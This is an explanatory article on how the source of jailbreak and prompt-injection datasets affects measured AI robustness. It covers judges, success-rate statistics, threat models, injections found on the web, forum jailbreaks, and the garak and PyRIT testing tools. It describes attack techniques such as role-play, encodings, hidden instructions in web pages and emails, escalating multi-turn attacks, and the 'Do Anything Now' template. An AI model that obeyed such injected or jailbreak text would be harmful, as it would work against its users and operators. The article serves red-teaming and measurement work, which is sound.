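# How the source of an attack dataset shapes measured AI robustness

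## What attack datasets are and how they are gathered

An attack dataset is a collection of inputs written to make an AI system do something that its developer, operator or user does not want. Security teams and researchers run these inputs against large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and against agents, which are language models that can also use tools such as an email account or a code editor. They then report the share of attacks that succeeded, usually as evidence of how robust the system is. That share depends on the attacks as well as on the system. The attacks come mainly from testing frameworks, which are software packages that generate attacks in bulk; public competitions, in which people write attacks for prizes; and sets that academic researchers curate. An attack set's provenance includes who or what wrote the attacks, which target they were written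 against, what feedback was available during writing, and which attacks were kept.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, suppose a developer trains a bookshop's chatbot never to reveal how a novel ends. A customer gets the ending anyway by asking for a scene in which two readers discuss the last chapter. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user. The techniques it lists include role-play, unusual text encodings, and translation into less common languages.

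Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest whose organisers told a model to translate the next sentence into Spanish. Instead of a sentence to translate, contestants had to type text that made the model print "I have been PWNED". This is direct injection, because the attacker writes to the model directly.

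Injection is indirect when the injected text is in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline. NIST attributes the weakness to language models taking in data and instructions through the same channel.

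*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user. Direct injection does not fit this division well, because the user is the attacker and the operator is the victim. The label on a dataset is therefore a poor guide to its contents. A set of role-play jailbreaks does not test whether an agent will follow instructions in a stranger's email.

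### Behaviours, judges and success rates

A behaviour is the harmful outcome an attack aims for, as opposed to the wording used to get it. In the bookshop example, revealing the ending is the behaviour, and asking for a scene is one of many possible wordings. A judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. For the email agent, a few lines of code can check whether the agent marked the message as read. Checking whether its summary hid the manipulation requires reading the summary, so Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to score the agent's reply from 0 to 10.

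*Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the number of successful attacks divided by the size of the test set, so 3 successes in 20 give 15%. According to the survey, studies differ mainly in how they decide what counts as a success.

The choice of judge alone can move an attack's measured success rate from near 100% to near zero. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. A rule that counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave 144 successes out of 150, or 96.0%. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the replies were gave 4, or 2.7%. The researchers point out that disagreement between judges does not by itself show which is wrong. But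 they also read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 had simply translated the request back into English, which is strong evidence against the refusal-phrase rule.

The denominator needs as much care. Many papers count goals instead of attempts, and treat a goal as reached if any of K attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

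Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%, even though no single attempt is more effective. Competition success rates also depend on which attempts are counted. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 attempts, a rate of 3.2%. Contestants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 of those attempts, and counting only these raises the rate to 12.8%.

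### A list of requests is not a list of attacks

AdvBench, one of the most used datasets, came out with the paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Its best-known part is a list of some 500 harmful behaviours phrased as plain instructions. The paper's premise is that most safety-trained models refuse these requests when asked directly, so the attack is whatever someone adds to a request to get past the refusal.

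*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a base harmful prompt from an attack. The base prompt P states what the attacker wants. An attack is a transformation τ that turns P into a new prompt P′ = τ(P), for instance by adding a suffix or encoding the text. Sending P unaltered is the special case in which τ changes nothing.

The AdvBench paper shows how much measured robustness depends on τ. GPT-3.5, then a current OpenAI model, complied with 1.8% of 388 bare requests. Adding a machine-optimised suffix raised the rate to as much as 47.4%, and it reached 86.6% when the researchers tried several suffixes per request and counted any success. Part of the increase from 47.4% to 86.6% comes from the extra attempts. Even so, a tester who had used only the bare requests would have reported that the model was almost perfectly robust.

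Later papers often blur the distinction between harmful requests and the jailbreak wordings used to disguise them. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) lists AdvBench as a jailbreak dataset, though its experiments add separate attack methods. *Behind the Mask* (2025) describes AdvBench as 520 "adversarial prompts" but notes in the next sentence that their intent is usually direct. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) keeps requests and wordings separate. It combines 520 AdvBench requests with six known jailbreak wordings to make 3,120 prompts, which therefore cover only 520 distinct requests and six ways of disguising them.

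Some datasets list actual attacks. *JailbreakBench* (2024) includes a repository of the strings that various methods produced, with the method, target model and number of queries for each. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts that people had shared online and built a separate set of forbidden questions to combine with them.

A request list can also yield a high score with no attack at all. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, 50 AdvBench requests in their original wording. With one reply per request, none succeeded under any of their judges. When they sent each request 100 times, the language-model judge marked at least one reply as a success for half of the requests. The true rate may be lower, because some of the replies were incoherent and judging 100 replies per request gives the judge many chances to err.

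### Five choices behind every set

Everyone who gathers attacks decides, knowingly or not, who writes them, against which target, with what feedback, what to keep and what to publish.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets, a wider class than attack datasets. About half were written by hand, mostly by their own creators. Another 26 expand templates, and language models generated 21 of the 102 released since 2023. Contest entrants and crowdworkers supplied far fewer. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older ones, so two datasets with different names may share material. A single dataset can also combine the work of different writers. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) drew on Reddit, GitHub, research papers and its own variants. An overall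 score on such a dataset averages over all these sources.

Attack datasets differ in which system the attacks were developed against. Some attackers work directly on the system being tested. Others develop an attack on one system and try it on another, and if it succeeds there, it is said to transfer. For any model released after the dataset, every attack in it is a transfer attack.

Attack datasets differ in how much feedback the attacker gets. Someone who writes a list of attacks by hand may never see a reply. Contestants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran read the agent's responses, tried again as often as they liked, and asked for a verdict when they were ready. Software can use feedback too. NIST describes automated red teaming as a loop in which an attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers and a judge scores the answers. An attack revised in response to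 the tested system's behaviour is called adaptive. Once a researcher saves the resulting attacks and replays them unchanged against every target, they become a fixed attack set and no longer respond to feedback.

A dataset's success rate depends partly on which attempts are kept. The HackAPrompt contest produced two datasets: 7.7% of the 560,161 prompts that people tried in its practice area succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 that they chose to submit. Selection can also even out differences between models. From their 8,648 successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues took at most nine for each pairing of model and behaviour, which left 2,679. A model that contestants broke hundreds of times on one behaviour therefore contributes no more attacks for that behaviour than a model they broke nine times.

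The same team released its testing software but withheld most of the attacks. Each participating laboratory received the attacks against its own models and against open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The British and American government AI institutes received everything. The public received 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, but had failed to transfer to any closed model. This selection is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it means that a tester who runs the 95 attacks on one of those closed models should expect almost none to work, however vulnerable the model is to the private attacks. Full publication also has a drawback, since developers can train the next model or filter on whatever is public.

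The table gives the usual pattern for each source; individual sets depart from it.

| Choice | Testing frameworks | Public competitions | Curated academic sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Maintainers write templates; code or an attacker model expands them | Contestants, from beginners to specialists | Researchers, often reusing older sets |
| Target | None in particular for stock prompts; the system under test for an attacker model | Systems the organisers chose | None for requests; often open-weight models for attacks |
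| Feedback | None for stock prompts; replies and scores for an attacker model | Live replies, usually with a verdict | None for requests; scores or model internals for optimised attacks |
| What is kept | Whatever the maintainers packaged, working or not | Often successes only | Items that pass the researchers' filters |
| What is published | Usually all of it | Anything from all of it to a small sample | Usually all of it |

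### From shared tricks to agent competitions

The earliest collections, from 2022, were handfuls of template prompts that researchers used to test injection. Ordinary users began to trade jailbreaks after the release of ChatGPT in November of that year. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, from 803 user accounts. Academic datasets soon followed. Röttger and colleagues count 13 from August 2023 to the end of 2024 that were designed to get past safety training.

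Prompt games and contests also appeared in 2023. In Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera, players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. The HackAPrompt contest drew more than 2,800 people, who wrote over 600,000 prompts. Around the same time, programmers began to package known attacks as software that anyone could run against a model. One example is garak, an open-source scanner whose tests are called probes.

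By 2025 the contests had shifted to agents. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues report, had 464 participants and 13 models. Its organisers at the security company Gray Swan planned to repeat it with new scenarios and newer models, and they have done so. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a new model, lists rounds from the last quarter of 2025 to August 2026 and a three-week public bug bounty against agent products already in use.

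### What a score predicts

A robustness score alone does not show whether the source of its attacks predicts how a system will fare against real attackers or makes the system look safer than it is. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, compared thirteen sets of requests for malicious code, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and concluded that the sets' refusal rates measure different things under the same name.

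Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, argue that popular community collections repeat old templates that many defences already recognise, which inflates those defences' scores. They also object that contestants optimise for a puzzle, such as printing a set phrase, so a filter trained on contest data may learn the style of the game and miss real attempts to steal data. Schulhoff and colleagues had already defended the set phrase on the grounds that a program can check it, it harms nobody, and an attacker who can force one exact string might also force the exact command that triggers a harmful action. Both arguments rest on what the prompts look like, and only a comparison of results can decide between them. One such comparison casts doubt on fixed attack sets in general. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published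 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Honest tests of the bookshop's chatbot can produce very different scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot must protect the endings of 50 novels and that three testers use the same judge. Anna takes a curated list of 50 plain requests, one per novel, and gets one ending, a success rate of 2%. Ben runs a testing framework that puts each request into ten stock wordings, and 40 of his 500 prompts succeed, or 8%. Chloe replays 200 contest attacks that had all beaten an older chatbot, and 70 still work, or 35%. If Ben's 40 successes gave away 20 different endings and he counted novels instead of prompts, he would report 40%, and his test would look harsher than Chloe's. None of the three testers reads the chatbot's refusals and tries something new in response, as a determined customer would.

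## Deciding which attacker a score should stand for

A tester has to choose an attacker before choosing any attacks. Whether it matters that Anna, Ben and Chloe ignore refusals depends on which customers the bookshop worries about. Stock wordings may be a fair test if most people who want an ending paste in a trick from the internet and give up when it fails, but they are too weak if a few enthusiasts will spend a weekend trying to get one.

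### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a drug trial. If 65% of the patients in a trial are alive after three years, doctors care about that figure because it suggests how other patients would fare. Statisticians call the unknown rate in the wider population the estimand, and the rate in the trial the estimate. An attack success rate is also an estimate, so Ben's 8% is useful to the bookshop only if it indicates how often prompts he did not send would succeed.

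Chouldechova and colleagues define the wider population with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- success criteria, s, which settle whether a reply to a given harmful request counts as a success;
- a goal distribution, 𝒟, which states what attackers ask for and how often they ask for each thing;
- conditions, C, which state what attackers have to work with, such as their resources, what they know about the system, and whether they can develop attacks on the system itself or must transfer them from another.

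For an attacker who makes one attempt, the quantity to estimate is the probability α that an attack τ succeeds on a request P drawn from 𝒟, where L is the tested system:

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)), P) = 1 ]

No tester can observe α. In practice a judge J stands in for the success criteria, and a list of n requests stands in for the goal distribution:

ASR = (1/n) Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)), Pᵢ)

The goal distribution is easy to overlook. Anna's 2% came from a single ending. Suppose it was the ending of the current bestseller, and nine in ten customers who want an ending want that one. Then about 90% of the customers who simply ask would succeed. Anna's arithmetic is correct, but her list weights every novel equally, while real customers want some endings more often than others.

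### Comparing like with like

Two success rates can show that one system is safer than another, or one attack stronger, only if they measure comparable quantities and each measures its own quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. They found invalid comparisons in well-cited jailbreak papers, equivalent to comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

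One of those papers reported that Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for GCG, the suffix optimiser from the AdvBench paper. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Its inventors collected 392 replies to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and had a scoring model pick the most harmful one. For GCG they collected only one reply. If each try has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful reply, 392 tries have a 98% chance of drawing at least one. The gap between 89% and 31% may therefore be due more to the number of replies than to the method.

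A large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had a similar flaw. It allowed about 50 attempts per request for each jailbreak but sent the unaltered requests only once, as a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies very random, and got at least one success for 83% of them. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, anyone who reports the best of many attempts should first show that the attack beats repeating the unaltered request.

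The requests themselves can make a score invalid. Without any jailbreak, models in the same comparison complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 "harmful" requests. Some of these were ordinary questions, such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. The original researchers had also reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often, over 80% of the time, on requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricts. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the policy for one, might break it for seven, and would not for two.

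Validity can also fail at the judge, even when a tester uses the same judge for every system. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per request, the expected ASR is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose that attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and that a judge labels about 80% of each system's replies correctly. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures as successes, so the expected ASR is 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the expected ASR is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Real judges can differ enough to reverse a ranking. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge scored a jailbreak at 24% on Anthropic's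 Claude Haiku and 40% on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

### One attempt or many

The number of attempts an attacker gets is part of what defines that attacker. If attempts are independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. The 39% figure suits an attacker who can freely try 50 times, while the 1% figure suits one who tries once.

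Real attempts are rarely independent, because requests differ in difficulty. Take 100 requests with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every request has a 1% chance, about 39 should succeed at least once in 50 attempts each. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the rest have none, the expected number falls to about 32. If the system always answers one request and never answers the other 99, the number stays at one regardless of how many attempts the attacker makes. For a given average, differences between requests always lower the expected number that succeed at least once over repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment. The success rate for single replies stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness of the replies,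 because fewer requests had practically no chance.

The attacker and the defender also make attempts dependent on one another. A filter that blocks a phrase once will block it every time, so 50 copies of a failed attack may be little more likely to succeed than one. An attacker who reads the refusals and revises the wording can do better than the formula predicts. An operator who notices the attempts and closes the account ends them early. A tester therefore has to measure the success rate for 50 attempts rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

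Different ways of combining the same results can stand for different attackers. Ben's 8% is the success rate for a customer who picks one of his ten stock wordings at random and tries it once. Suppose the best of the ten worked on 12 of the 50 novels. Then 24% is the rate for a customer who has heard which wording works best, though Ben should confirm that figure on other novels, because he picked the winner after seeing the results. The 40% that Ben gets by counting novels is the rate for a customer who tries all ten. The term "Top-1" can refer to either of the last two figures. Chouldechova and colleagues found one paper that used it for the single best wording and another that used it for any success on a given request.

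### Injections found on the web

The goal distribution and the conditions are partly questions of fact, and by 2026 there was some evidence about what attackers outside the laboratory do. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. Tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted the matches, handling those with the same structure as a group, and kept only text that functions as an instruction to a machine. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The researchers added injections found through Censys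 and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages.

Most of these injections are copies. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of those account for 95% of cases. The most common, which tells the model to return random numbers, accounts for 23%. The search method exaggerates this uniformity somewhat, because it looks for known phrases and misses attacks worded differently. The researchers describe their total as a lower bound that leaves out disguised injections, unfamiliar ones, and many in languages other than English.

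About 70% of the injections are in parts of a web response that a browser never displays. More than half of the total are in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page. Others are in code comments or in metadata for search engines. An agent that receives only the visible text of a page would not receive these injections.

The table shows what the injections were for. The categories overlap, because reviewers could give an injection more than one purpose.

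| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The typical injection in the Common Crawl sample comes from a website owner who objects to automated visitors. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections, and users posting comments had placed under 2%. An agent test in which a stranger's message tries to steal data therefore covers a goal that hardly appears in this collection. The test is still worth keeping because one theft can do more harm than thousands of spoiled summaries, but its success rate doesn't indicate how often anyone attempts such an attack.

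Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They drew 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, each in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers reduced pages to plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Small models followed 8% of the injections in that format. The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, for the complete server response. However, 26% of those trials ended in errors, mainly because the input was too long for some models, and these errors are not evidence of resistance.

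These rates also assume a particular threat model. The sample counts each distinct wording once, however many pages it appears on, so 1.6% is the rate across wordings, not across encounters on the web. The task was to summarise, so the experiment does not show whether an agent with access to a bank account would have acted on the instructions.

Google searched the same archive in 2026 and reached a similar view of the attackers. It found pranks, attempts to improve search rankings, and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few injections that tried to steal data or destroy files looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025, but it saw malicious injections increase by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

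Attacks look more threatening in data from security products. In 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on injections detected by its own monitoring. Pointless output was again the most common aim, at 28.6%, but 14.2% of cases were attempts to destroy data. One page advertised a scam product and contained 24 hidden injections telling an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Its author disguised the instruction in many ways, including invisible characters, several languages and layers of encoding. Most site owners put in far less effort, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad-review system. The shares are approximate. For attempts to get past content moderation, the report gives 9.5% in its text and 5.5% in its chart.

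The two collections differ in how many injections were hidden. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% were in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible ones, under 2% of their total. Part of the gap probably comes from where each team looked, since the academic collection includes thousands of injections in HTTP headers, where nothing is visible. A tester who copied either collection's proportions would also reproduce the effects of how that team searched.

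Some injections arrive in the user's own message, so a test set made of poisoned web pages does not cover them. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all real businesses. The links sat behind buttons that offered an AI summary of an article. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools that a website owner can install as a plug-in.

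Criminals have started to use injections too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both campaigns, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that another company, Forcepoint, found more injections, with aims including fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys. These cases show that such attackers exist, but not how common they are.

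### Jailbreaks found in forums and chat logs

Jailbreaks leave different traces, because the attacker talks to the model and doesn't need to publish anything. Some evidence comes from the jailbreaks people choose to share. Of the 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues found posting jailbreaks in 2023, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts posted over more than 100 days and shared an average of nine jailbreaks each. The most active user refined and posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to newer models as they came out. A collection of forum jailbreaks therefore mixes the work of many casual posters with that of a few persistent ones.

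Shared jailbreaks work less often after developers respond, but small edits can make them effective again. Shen and colleagues tested their collection on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023 and found that 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. The most effective prompts still succeeded 47.7% of the time. Changing 5% of their words raised that rate to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. A tester who only replayed the old prompts would have measured how the system fares against people who copy and paste, and missed how much more often attackers can succeed with a little editing.

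Old templates can still work. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a contest in which people tried to jailbreak a model. It reports that versions of "Do Anything Now", a role-play jailbreak that had circulated since early 2023, succeeded at least once on every task where contestants tried them.

Chat logs show what people type as well as what they choose to share. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines 2.2 million conversations from public chatbots, a website for sharing chats, and two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversation on measures such as vocabulary, readability and compressibility. The researchers suggest that there is a practical limit to how complex human attacks get, and that developers can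 concentrate on defending against attacks up to that limit.

That conclusion depends heavily on what Creo and colleagues counted as a jailbreak. Software scored each message for toxicity. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model scored above a threshold, and as a failed one if only the user did. A polite request that obtained working malware would count as normal conversation, and so would an encoded request that the software could not read. A user who swore at a chatbot and got a mild answer would count as a failed attacker. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge does not match the success criteria. The study is better evidence about rude conversations than about skilled attacks, and Creo and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attackers might exceed the ceiling.

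### What these records leave out

Public records underrepresent attacks that their creators want to keep private. Shen and colleagues found that one family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit because Discord users had asked each other in comments not to post the prompts in public, where developers might see them. A dataset collected from Reddit alone during those months would have missed a family already in use.

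Targeted attacks are even harder to collect. A website can show an injection to one company's agent and a harmless page to everyone else, including the crawler that fills an archive. Crawlers also skip most pages behind a login, and they cannot reach a user's inbox or a company's documents. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026* describes attempts to extract confidential data from document stores connected to agents, which no web archive would contain. Attacks can also arrive through agent skills, packages of instructions that users install in an agent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822 referred the agent to untrusted outside sources for instructions. An attacker could exploit such a reference, but its presence does not show that anyone has.

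Successful attacks also often go unseen. The web studies count instructions that someone has planted, whether or not an agent ever read them. Unit 42 rated the severity of attacks by what the attackers intended, because defenders have little visibility into which ones succeed. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant recommend one product over another, the user may never suspect it, and no one will report it. Failed and clumsy attacks are easier to notice, so the public record probably understates attackers' capability by an unknown amount.

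### Opportunists, persistent experts and well-funded teams

An opportunist uses attacks already in circulation and moves on if they fail. The one-time forum posters, the site owners who copy a template and the companies that install a ready-made button mostly fit this description. For this attacker, a score should measure how often current templates succeed on the first try or the first few, with common templates counting for more. A fixed attack set can measure this well if someone keeps it up to date. Many of the templates will be near-duplicates, which fairly reflects what opportunists send.

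A skilled, persistent attacker reads the replies, changes the attack and tries again for days or weeks. This group includes the 28 long-standing accounts in the forum study and many of the people who report jailbreaks to companies for a reward. The methods of those who report jailbreaks can differ from those on the forums. The 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) come mostly from Anthropic's bug bounty and from testers at the British and American government AI institutes, and 19 of them use ciphers to disguise both the request and the answer. For this kind of attacker, a tester should report the share of goals that someone reaches within a stated number of attempts or hours, with live feedback. A running contest comes close to these conditions, but reusing its saved attacks later does not.

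A well-funded team can employ several such people, automate the search for attacks, practise on similar systems and wait for the right moment. None of the web, forum and chat-log studies describes a team like this, so testers have to reason from what it could do. The government institutes' testers are probably the nearest stand-in. For this attacker, an average over many goals matters less than whether any attack reaches the one goal that counts, and how much effort that attack takes to find. Chouldechova and colleagues allow for this kind of testing, in which people try to show that a failure is possible rather than measure how often it happens. A thorough, adaptive search that finds nothing is some evidence of safety, but a list of old attacks that all fail is very little evidence that a system would withstand such a team.

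Of the bookshop's three scores, Anna's 2% is the success rate of people who simply ask, assuming they want every novel equally, and Ben's 8% is an opportunist's. Chloe's 35% is harder to place because skilled people wrote her attacks but nobody revised them for this chatbot. It best fits an opportunist who has found an unusually good collection of attacks.

If opportunists often get the endings with stock wordings, stronger attackers with the same goal can too, because a determined customer can use the same wordings. But a chatbot that withstands every stock wording may still reveal its endings to the first person who reads a refusal carefully and rephrases the question.

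## Using probes generated by testing frameworks

Ben didn't need to know how to write attacks to test the bookshop's chatbot, because his testing framework supplied the ten wordings, sent them, judged the replies and calculated the success rate. How well that rate measures the chatbot's robustness depends on where the framework got its prompts. Some frameworks replay prompts that their maintainers packaged in advance. Others use a language model to write new prompts during the test, and several popular ones can do both.

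### How a garak scan works

garak is a free scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA. Its current release, 0.18.0, has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, divide the software into four main parts:

- A generator connects garak to the system being tested. Despite its name, it produces the system's replies, not the attacks.
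- A probe sends prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure, such as writing malware.
- A detector is the judge. It gives each reply a score between 0 and 1.
- A buff is an optional step that alters prompts before garak sends them, for instance by paraphrasing or encoding them.

In a scan, each probe sends its prompts to the target through the generator. According to garak's configuration guide, the tool sends each prompt five times by default, because a language model may answer differently each time. The probe's detector then scores the replies, with a default threshold of 0.5 for a hit, or successful attack. garak also sets a default soft limit of 256 prompts for each probe that can adjust its size, so a tester who doesn't change this setting may run only part of a large set.

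Many probes send a fixed list of prompts in order, regardless of how the target replies. One probe in the original release instead used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write each message in response to the target's last one. The developers had trained GPT-2 on conversations in which people provoked toxic replies. In a trial, the probe drew toxic replies from all seven models tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for an older model from Meta. The current release still includes both kinds of probe.

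garak reports results in two ways. The pooled rate is the share of all replies that are hits. The other measure, hit@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k replies to the same prompt is a hit. For a prompt with n replies, of which c are hits,

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. garak then averages over prompts. If every prompt gets one hit in five replies, the pooled rate is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. The reason for the second measure, according to garak's *Reporting*, is that an attacker who can keep retrying needs only one success. Even so, hit@5 describes someone who resends the same prompt five times, not someone who rewrites it.

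The developers advise against treating any of these rates as a general measure of robustness. Derczynski and colleagues call it pointless to use garak results as a benchmark, because every user can configure a different test. Garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to whether the results have scientific validity, since the probes share no common scale. Garak can calculate a single score from 1 to 5 for users who must have one, but its *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* limits comparisons to runs with the same version and settings. A newer version will probably give the same system a worse score.

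garak also compares each target with a selection of recent models. As garak's *Calibration* points out, a system can do well in that comparison and still fail often, if the other models fail often too.

### Tools that write attacks during the test

PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, has similar parts under different names: datasets of prompts, converters that alter them, targets that receive them and scorers that judge the replies. Testers can stack converters, for instance by translating a prompt and then encoding it. PyRIT also has attacks in which a model writes the prompts during the conversation. The simplest of these, according to Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, is the loop of attacker model, target and judge described earlier. The tester states an objective, such as getting the ending of a particular novel, and the attacker model keeps writing new messages until it succeeds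 or reaches a turn limit.

Other attacks build on this loop. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, trying a different approach after a refusal. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) develops several prompts at once, drops the weak ones and continues from the most promising.

Because the attacker model adapts its prompts to the target, two systems rarely receive the same ones. The success rate therefore depends on both the attacker model and the target, and a stronger attacker model can raise it even if the target stays the same. Replaying stock prompts avoids this problem, but the tester can't adapt the wording to the target.

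The name of a tool is not enough to tell which kind of attack a tester ran. PyRIT can also send fixed scripts and has its own version of garak's encoding probes, while garak has probes based on TAP.

### How 39 ingredients make 1,200 prompts

Frameworks can build large sets cheaply by combining parts. Suppose Ben wants to know whether encoding can get forbidden text past the chatbot's safeguards. He has 20 payloads, which are pieces of text the chatbot should never print; 15 encodings, such as Base64 and Morse code; and 4 templates that ask the chatbot to decode something. Combining them in every possible way gives

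20 × 15 × 4 = 1,200 prompts

from 20 + 15 + 4 = 39 ingredients. With five replies to each prompt, the scan collects 6,000 replies.

Each template appears in 300 of the prompts, each encoding in 80 and each payload in 60. Suppose the chatbot complies with every prompt that uses one template and with none that use the other three. The success rate is 300 in 1,200, or 25%. A developer who adds one rule blocking that template's wording cuts the rate to zero. The new report shows 300 fewer successful prompts, but the developer has fixed only one weakness, and an attacker who rewords the template may get around the fix.

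The 20 real encoding probes in garak work in much the same way, and by default they share the same collections of payloads. Some hardly differ. The Base16 and hex probes use the same encoding, one with capital letters and the other with lowercase. The Base64 probe uses four Python functions whose outputs differ at most in two symbols and a line break.

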